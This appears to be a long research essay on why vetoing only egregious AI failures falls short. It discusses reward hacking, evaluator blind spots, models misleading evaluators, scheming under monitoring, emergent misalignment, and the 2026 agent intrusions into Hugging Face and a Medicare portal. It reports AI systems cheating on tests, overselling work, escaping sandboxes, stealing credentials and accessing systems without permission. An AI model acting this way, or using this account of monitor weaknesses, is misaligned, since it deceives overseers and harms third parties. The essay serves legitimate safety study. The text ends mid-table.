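In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, earning reward when the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward rose while the code got worse. Under MONA, the model received approval for writing good tests, whether or not the code later passed them, so it had no reason to make them easy. In a simpler experiment, an agent moved boxes in view of a camera that was supposed to end the task after one box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view and kept collecting reward for more boxes, while the MONA agent stopped after one.

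A veto could have prevented the blocked camera only if the evaluator had recognised the trick. MONA removed the incentive to set it up, so the evaluator did not have to detect it. Under MONA, a model can still exploit a mistake within a single step, such as a rounding rule that looks correct to a hurried reviewer, and approval would reinforce that rule.

The evaluator also has to know which steps are promising. An evaluator who saw no point in Move 37 would have withheld approval, and AlphaGo would have learned not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method may give up some such performance in return for plans that people can follow. A bank that used this method would need reviewers who could judge, before any payments went through, whether a permanent log or a pair of locks would be the better foundation for the next ten years.

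## What training does to the failures an evaluator misses

The main objection to most of these designs is that training favours any output that scores well and passes, including harmful ones the evaluator overlooks. An evaluator who misses few failures in a random sample may miss nearly all the failures that training selects.

### How selection concentrates misses

Suppose the bank's system writes 1,000 versions of the payment software, and tests score each one. 100 of the versions cheat, for instance by making the books appear to balance, and every cheat outscores every honest version. The reviewers block 90 of the cheats and no honest versions. Of the 910 versions that pass, only 10 are cheats, or about 1.1 per cent, but they have the ten highest scores. The bank would almost certainly get honest code if it picked a passing version at random, but it is certain to install a cheat if it picks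 the one with the highest score.

More generally, if a fraction c of outputs cheat and the evaluator misses a fraction m of the cheats, the chance that at least one cheat gets through among n outputs is

1 − (1 − cm)ⁿ.

With c and m both at 10 per cent, this is 1 per cent for a single output, 63 per cent for 100 and almost 100 per cent for 1,000. If the evaluator missed only a tenth as many cheats, the figure for 1,000 outputs would fall to 63 per cent, so a tenfold improvement in the evaluator only offsets a tenfold increase in the number of outputs.

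Reinforcement learning repeats this process. If the trainer reinforced only the ten best passing versions, the model would learn only from cheats the reviewers had missed. The next batch would contain more cheats of that kind, so the reviewers' 90 per cent catch rate on the first batch would no longer apply.

The example assumes that cheating always scores better. If cheats scored the same as honest code on average, selection would leave their share at 1.1 per cent. Two of the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) began to cheat when their true reward levelled off, and two others when it fell, although the cheating may itself have caused the fall. A model that can still improve honestly may have less to gain from cheating.

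Selection can also make robots less safe. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a program chose whichever of N possible robot actions an imperfect verifier rated highest. In one group of safety tasks, raising N from 30 to 75 increased violations of the safety limits from 10 to 18 per cent and reduced safe completions from 82 to 70 per cent. In another task, the robot always put a banana where it belonged, but violations rose from 40 to 80 per cent as N went from 5 to 50. These settings showed the effect especially clearly, and in another, performance partly recovered at the highest N.

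### When a penalty deters cheating

A penalty might stop the model from producing cheats in the first place. Suppose a cheat earns g more than honest work if the evaluator misses it, and B less if the evaluator catches it. If the chance of a miss is m, cheating pays on average when

m·g > (1 − m)·B.

The penalty B must therefore exceed g·m/(1 − m) to deter cheating. If g is 10 points and the evaluator misses 10 per cent of cheats, a penalty of just over 1.1 points is enough. At a miss rate of 50 per cent the penalty must exceed 10 points, and at 99 per cent it must exceed 990. A large enough penalty will deter cheating as long as the evaluator catches some cheats and the system can't tell which ones will be caught.

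The penalty fails to deter cheating if the system can predict which cheats the evaluator will miss. Suppose there are ten kinds of cheat, all equally common at first. One evaluator catches 90 per cent of each kind at random. Another always catches nine kinds and never catches the tenth. Both miss 10 per cent of cheats overall. Under the first evaluator, a penalty of 2 points deters every kind. Under the second, it deters only the nine kinds that get caught. For the tenth, the miss rate m is 1, so the system gains by cheating whenever g is above zero, however large the penalty B is. The system can find the tenth kind by trial and error, as the Road Runner agent found its classifier's blind spot.

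Large penalties also have a cost if the evaluator raises false alarms. If honest work triggers one with probability f, it loses fB on average, and cheating pays when

m·g > (1 − m − f)·B.

The expression in brackets is the J that Gupta and Joshi use for noisy checkers. If J is zero or negative, no penalty deters cheating. Even when J is positive, the penalty B can be too large. Suppose honest code earns 10 points more than an empty file and f is 1 per cent. Once B exceeds 1,000, the model does best by submitting empty files. A penalty just below that limit would still deter a 10-point cheat that the evaluator missed up to 98 per cent of the time, so when misses are unpredictable, penalties can deter cheating despite false alarms and a high miss rate.

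*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives some experimental support for distinguishing random errors from exploitable ones. When the features a verifier relied on were flipped at random, the trained model's true reward declined gently and the reward the verifier reported fell faster, so the model was better than its training score implied. As the title indicates, verifiers that err in the model's favour are the greater danger.

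### Reward models pushed too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators, and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of outputs. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and used the large one to check whether the outputs had really improved. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score peaked and fell.

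When the developer simply generates n outputs and keeps the best, the true gain follows the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model would typically produce. For n outputs, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly exploitation cancels the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 outputs. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 outputs, and it then held up in a test with 60,000.

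Simple noise cannot explain the decline. If a reward model's score were the true score plus an independent, bell-shaped error, selecting for high scores would favour some outputs that scored well by luck, but true quality would still rise with the score. Either the errors followed some other pattern or something besides noise contributed. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did, but both were small by current standards and no human evaluated their outputs.

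Better verifiers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using one of two AI verifiers to check each answer against a rubric. The weaker verifier agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time. Its scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger verifier agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time. The model trained with it exploited errors less, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the points that the verifier newly awarded.

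### Models that learned to convince people

Training against a reward model could also produce outputs that mislead the people whose judgements the reward model imitates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and one on judgements of this task. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators also tended to write simple tests. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table compares their verdicts on the model's outputs before and after training.

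| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training had barely made the answers more correct. When answering questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In programming, they wrote tangled code that often passed every test the evaluators thought of, although training had never used those tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless.

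However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. When they gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. Roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

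Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design. Even so, Wen and colleagues' result is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence of what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, because the model can then earn more reward only by being persuasive. Hard-to-check tasks may come close to that situation.

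*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence between approval and honesty. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### Overselling and cheating in recent models

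Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the password-locking experiments, describes the same tendency in everyday use. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He thinks their ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do good work, especially when the work is hard to check. On some kinds of task, he saw Claude Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

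In one case, Greenblatt asked a copy of the model to merge the methods that several other copies had used on the same problem. That copy didn't clearly point out that one method had scored so well because of blatant cheating, but it said so as soon as he asked. AI reviewers also missed a lot of cheating. They caught more when he told them what kind to look for, but even then they sometimes believed a misleading write-up. The runs that cheated tended to look better despite achieving less, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress.

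This is mostly one person's experience with two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt says he gives models unusually difficult tasks and lets them work alone for long periods, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible. He suspects the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training rather than deliberate sabotage. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that it will all but vanish. Both estimates are for work as demanding, relative to the model's abilities, as his own. He thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

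He expects overselling to be harder to eliminate than flagrant cheating, because it is often unclear whether the model misbehaved or made an innocent mistake. A reviewer who vetoed only egregious failures would probably let much of the oversold work through.

Developers measure the more flagrant kind with tasks that a model cannot complete honestly, and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, an independent summary, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, the same rate as Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat reduced the rate to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7 but only to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* gives the same figures. These rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 attempts in each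 condition, so small differences between models mean little.

Newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did not deceive in any of Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

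Failures look much rarer when the developer counts them in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to gain improper access to a service. It did so in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, while trying to complete the user's task. This figure includes only what the monitoring caught, and it cannot be compared with the 45 per cent for Opus 4.7, which comes from tasks chosen to make cheating tempting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted opportunities to cheat and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

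### Remedies and what they cost

None of this evidence requires a model that sets out to defeat its evaluator. Training can fit a model to an evaluator's mistakes just as it can fit a model to errors in any other data, and developers have some familiar remedies for that. (If penalties also change a model's aims, these remedies may not be enough.)

One remedy is to keep some checks out of training, as Shah and colleagues advise. Suppose the bank has a second check that catches 90 per cent of cheats, independently of the first. Used as an extra filter, it would remove about nine of the ten cheats that passed the first, but the remaining one would still have the highest score. The second check is more useful for diagnosis, because when nine of the ten best versions fail it, the bank learns that its tests reward cheating and can repair them before training again.

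The drawback is that the bank cannot train the model directly on what this check finds. It can still make the check less reliable by retraining until nothing fails. If every new version still cheated, and each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so in a way the check missed, a cheating version would more likely than not have passed by the seventh attempt. The second check may also not be independent to begin with. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the system doing the work had already used other reviews as guidance.

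Developers can also update their evaluators by retraining them on new exploits, hiring people with fresh approaches or giving them better information. Chandna and colleagues made a large difference by supplying the stories that the questions were about, though each run with the longer texts used about eight high-end processors for three days. New labels take expert time, and somebody has to discover an exploit before an evaluator can learn to spot it. Greenblatt's checks for two specific problems solved about 80 per cent of one and half of the other. He doubts that a general-purpose check, designed without human judgement, would have done as well.

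Delayed outcomes could expose some of what reviewers miss. Six months after installing the software, the bank could compare its books with customers' own records and reward the model according to the result. By then customers might have lost money for six months, and the bank might have replaced the model. In Christiano's bound for low-stakes decisions, the possible loss grows in proportion to the delay before retraining. Some questions, such as whether a research programme is worth pursuing, may have no clear answer even after years. Greenblatt also warns that rewarding long-run results could teach a model to tamper with the evidence over the same period.

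The remaining remedy is to optimise less. If the bank chose at random among the 100 highest-scoring versions that passed, its chance of installing a cheat would fall from 100 to 10 per cent. Choosing at random from the top half of all 910 that passed would reduce it to about 2.2 per cent, but the bank would usually get less capable software. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the model's true quality at a given distance from the original.

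More human judgement allows more optimisation, but at a steep price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more improvement and may do harm. To make use of twice the K, a developer must square the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and the gain then rises by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a large reward model in place of people, so they could always measure the true score. The bank has no such score for software beyond its engineers' understanding, and would have to guess when to stop.

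## What penalising only egregious failures teaches a model about its aims

A model that is never caught stealing may have any of several aims. One version of the bank's system might write honest code because it cares what happens to customers. Another might obey a ban on theft without otherwise caring about customers. A third might avoid only the thefts it expects reviewers to find. As long as the reviewers find no theft, their veto gives all three versions the same score. The model's aims are then underdetermined, meaning that reviewers cannot tell from the score which version training has produced.

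The versions would behave differently in situations that the reviewers never judged. Suppose a manager asks for code to charge a legal but confusing fee that mostly customers with little money will end up paying. The caring version would object, while the rule-following version would write the code because the fee breaks no rule. If the bank later dismissed its reviewers, only the evasive version would start to steal.

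Machine learning has long had this problem. OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learns to identify the hospital that took an X-ray instead of the features of the disease. A language model may likewise learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. Its behaviour in training can still look entirely correct.

Asking evaluators for rankings would solve only part of the problem. If caring about customers led to noticeably better software, evaluators would rank the caring version above the rule-following one. But the evasive version could also write excellent software to please the evaluators, and it would have more to gain from doing so if they ranked its work.

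### A norm that works like a price

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that training may even favour the evasive version. It starts by observing that a reward can express "do not steal" only as a penalty. Someone who accepts a norm against betraying a confidence doesn't count the profit as a reason to do it, but a reward puts the profit and the betrayal on the same scale, so a large enough profit can outweigh the norm. Training also applies the penalty only when somebody notices the violation.

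One example is an email agent that negotiates deals and must never disclose private messages. An agent that is always discreet and one that leaks only when it won't be caught behave identically whenever a reviewer would notice a leak. Work that nobody scores has no effect on training. The leaking agent earns more than the discreet one only when a leak is the only way to close the deal and someone scores the negotiation but would miss the leak.

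Suppose the bank trains its system on 1,000 coding tasks, and 20 of them have faulty tests that only a cheat can pass. The reviewers would notice cheating on 15 of these and miss it on the other five. A model that never cheats completes 980 tasks, while one that cheats only where the reviewers would miss it completes 985. Baum and colleagues call the reward for completing tasks "goal pressure". A developer can lower it by also rewarding an honest report that a task is impossible. If such a report earned full marks, both models would score 1,000, and cheating would give no advantage.

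Baum and colleagues argue that training favours complying only when watched, but they do not claim that every trained model ends up doing so. A small advantage on five tasks might matter less than the habits a model forms on the other 995. They reply that nobody could confirm this by watching the model, because a model that behaves well when apparently unobserved may have recognised a test. This limits how confident a developer can be about any one model, but experiments can still show what pushes models towards one aim or another.

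### What decides between equal scores

When two policies earn the same reward, the model's earlier training can determine which one it learns. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested this with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. They first trained it to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to know how oversight works. None of this training included examples of the model behaving differently when watched.

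The model was then trained on jobs in which company policy went against the user's interests. As a sales agent, for example, it had to recommend a paid plan to people who needed only the free one. Training rewarded compliance with the policy, and every training episode was monitored, so a model that always complied and one that complied only when watched would earn the same reward. Before this training, the model followed the policies 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In nearly all the monitored cases where it complied, it wrote in its reasoning that complying would satisfy its overseers and let it go on helping people.

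After the same training, a control model without the implanted goal showed no such gap in two of the three jobs. It showed some gap in the third, but apparently because of how it read the policy rather than because it was reasoning about oversight. So the reward did not distinguish between the two behaviours, but it did not force the model into the evasive one either. The effect also appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had worded the requests to bring out as much of the scheming motive as possible, and the model served its users better when nobody was watching. The experiment therefore shows how an aim can survive training, but gives little evidence of how often a harmful one would arise.

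Pretraining influences aims too. When Anthropic's researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional dilemma and called the AI in the story by another name, it misbehaved considerably more often. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on its pretraining data, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AI made the model misbehave less, although the stories did not depict the test dilemmas.

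What a model learns also depends on the rest of the reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks that they could complete properly but on which breaking a rule earned more reward. The models could come to break rules frequently even when these tasks were a minority of the training data, and they went on to break rules on new tasks. Learned safe behaviour also carried over to new tasks.

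### From one bad habit to many

When evaluators miss a failure, the model can learn to misbehave in other ways too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

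The meaning of the training examples seems to matter as much as the behaviour they contain. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching, Betley's group did not find the broader misconduct. One interpretation is that a model trained to harm unsuspecting users learns to play a malicious character, while a model that helps a teacher does not. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers.

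Adding good examples to the training data may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure code. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved badly 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip.

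In November 2025 Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have similar effects. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it built a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

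Ordinary safety training with human feedback only partly repaired the damage. The model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming. One likely reason is that such training consists mostly of chat. Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for misconduct by the Claude 4 models, whose safety training included almost no tasks in which the model used tools. When they added tool definitions to some of the chat exercises, though the tools were useless for the request, the model's conduct in agentic tests improved faster. If a bank's reviewers only asked the model about its intentions, they would be testing its behaviour in chat, which safety training repairs best.

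A later Anthropic experiment produced a model with a narrower aim. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, which it never did before this training. Yet it appeared aligned wherever there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no attempts by the model to preserve itself or sabotage research. It had apparently learned to aim for a high score on the task in front of it, and ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of this.

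### Permission to cheat

How far misconduct spreads seems to depend partly on whether the model regards the cheating as forbidden. Inoculation prompting exploits this by adding an instruction during training that allows or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when the model is later used. One such instruction, in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

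Wichers and colleagues, in one of two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketch why this might work. Let T* be the level of cheating that the reward encourages and Tₛ the level the model already shows when it receives the instruction. The change in its behaviour without the instruction is then roughly

k(T* − Tₛ),

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose the reward encourages cheating on 80 per cent of tasks and the model normally cheats on 5 per cent. Ordinary training would push it up by 75 points. If the instruction makes it cheat on 75 per cent of tasks from the start, training can add only 5 points, and no more than that carries over as long as k is at most 1.

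In Anthropic's study, permission to cheat greatly reduced the broader misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating made it much worse. This is a problem for a veto, which clearly marks theft as forbidden. If reviewers then miss some thefts and the tests reward them, the model learns to do what it has been taught is wrong. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already gives this kind of permission, called inoculation, when training Claude, as a backstop against undetected hacks.

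Independent evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and it became broadly misaligned as it learned to cheat. With inoculation prompts, it still learned to cheat but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the method's effect.

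The unwanted trait also does not disappear. Tan and colleagues, who proposed the name, found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that telling an inoculated model it was evil easily brought the misconduct back. Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also bring it back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers use the method.

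Changing the model's beliefs about cheating did not work as a substitute. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model defended this view in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

### Training against covert actions

The real training effort closest to penalising only egregious failures is one that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. It trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the training brought gains, but describe them as hard to separate from the models' improved ability to recognise a test. The gains weakened only slightly when the models were trained further to improve their abilities.

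Training can lower the measured rate of covert action just by teaching a model to recognise tests. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a rate of 10 per cent. If training teaches it to recognise 95 per cent of the tests and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent, even though the model acts covertly as often as before when it believes its actions are real.

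Monitored behaviour can be a poor guide to unmonitored behaviour. On five coding tasks in *Propensities Please* (2026), a model never cheated in 100 monitored attempts, but it cheated in 16 per cent of attempts when told that nobody was monitoring. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents designed to expose such behaviour, the unmonitored rate rose to 58 per cent and the monitored rate stayed at zero. Both before and after fine-tuning, the model never cheated in responses where it expressed doubt about the claim that nobody was monitoring. A test of unobserved behaviour therefore has to convince the model that it is unobserved.

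After its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that it had not found signs of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests such as a security exercise in which a model must either give up or break the rules.

### A few absolute prohibitions

If a veto leaves the model's aims open, a developer can try to state them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies on the model's judgement. According to a passage quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), clear rules make behaviour predictable and easy to evaluate, but they cannot anticipate every situation and may do harm when a model follows them rigidly. The passage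 adds that judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. Anthropic also explains its reasons to the model at length, because it thinks this makes training more likely to cultivate good values.

The best argument for relying on prohibitions is that people can check them without judging overall quality, which is also the best argument for a veto. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) gives the example of whether an answer contains instructions for making weapons. The paper also argues that preferences for good answers reward flattery along with quality, while prohibitions do not. It cites Claude as less inclined to flatter than models trained mainly on preferences, although those models differ from Claude in many other ways. A firm prohibition also gives users less room to argue for an exception, which matters a lot when a single exception could be catastrophic.

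But a prohibition gives no guidance on the cases it leaves out. A model with no other guidance would not object to the bank's confusing fee. Prohibitions may also teach a model less about the character it is meant to have. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) contrasts "I am risk-averse", which describes a character, with "Whenever X, I do Y", which ties a rule to one situation. The paper recommends the first form and cites several other groups that found that explained values generalise better than rules or demonstrations.

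### Rules, reasons and penalties compared

Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing a veto alone. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. They then had it respond to about 10,000 similar dilemmas, discarded every response in which it misbehaved, and trained it on the rest. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. Filtering the responses by how a model ranked them for human preferences worked even less well.

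Adding reasons to the examples made a much larger difference. The researchers prompted the model to discuss its values while responding, then trained it on those responses without the prompt, and misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. The model did the right thing in both sets of examples, but in the later set it also explained why. More data of this kind lowered the rate to about 1 per cent.

Training the model to advise people who faced dilemmas of their own produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

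Anthropic got these results on its own models by training them to imitate good examples, not by reinforcement learning with a penalty. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later rewards contradict the rules a model was taught. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, the same five rules in three ways: giving no reason, saying that its constitution assigned them, or giving a reason based on a value. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the rules, it gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests after 60 steps of training, up from 8 per cent. Models trained on the rules reached 60 per cent after the same number of steps and roughly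 caught up after 120.

The rules did change how the models justified themselves. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models given rules argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The model without the rules argued this way 34 per cent of the time. The kind of reason given for the rules made little difference, but the value used was support for America. The rule against harm was based on the claim that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, so the experiment did not test whether concern for the victims would have worked better.

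Khursheed and colleagues also describe a study by Li and colleagues, which compared rules alone with the same rules plus the values behind them. The explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it, but the study did not then reward the models for breaking the rules. Together, the experiments suggest that explaining reasons works considerably better than only removing bad examples, but that neither reasons nor rules reliably keep working when models are rewarded for violations.

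Baum and colleagues therefore recommend designing the system to make a violation impossible, whatever the model's aims, when no gain could justify it and the developer can specify it in advance. The bank could run the payment software on a platform that refuses transfers to unregistered accounts. This would stop the crude theft without anyone having to know why the model behaves well, but not a rounding rule that moves money between registered accounts.

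## Whether serious harm would look like a blatant failure

A veto on egregious failures protects people only if the worst harms look egregious to an evaluator. Defenders of the veto expect they will, because doing irrecoverable harm would probably require an AI system to break into computers, seize money or other resources, or help someone build a weapon. People can recognise such acts without judging the quality of the system's work.

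### Acts of a recognisable kind

An evaluator doesn't have to understand how a system entered a computer to see that it should not be there, just as a homeowner who can't pick a lock can still recognize a burglar in the kitchen. The evaluator does need to know what the system had permission to access, which requires information more than skill.

Two incidents in 2026 fit this description. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal denied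 it access to some information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "obviously unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, considered the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The two politicians could condemn the act before learning how much damage it had done.

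Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised the problem too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. Another wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on for the sake of its goal. If agents doing the task could tell, an AI reviewer with no stake in it probably could have too. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring techniques in its investigation, so this test may overstate how well they work.

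A reviewer may still need context to recognise serious harm. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software, so their actions would have looked like ordinary work to a reviewer who didn't know which machines the test covered. Similarly, a single step towards making a bomb may look like routine chemistry, even though anyone can recognise a request for a bomb.

The incidents also can't show what share of serious harms would be blatant, because people report only the harms they recognise. If an AI system had introduced a subtle error into a safety study in June, the error would probably have gone unreported.

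### From the act to its recognition

An act can be blatant to anyone who looks at it and still go unnoticed for weeks. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent taking part in unauthorised communication and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents, but Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Evaluations resumed, and on 11 July agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

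Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system was behind it. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

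The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), during a review of past activity that covered billions of runs. It then waited until 10 September to email a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and that the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

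| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter | 11 July | 18 June |
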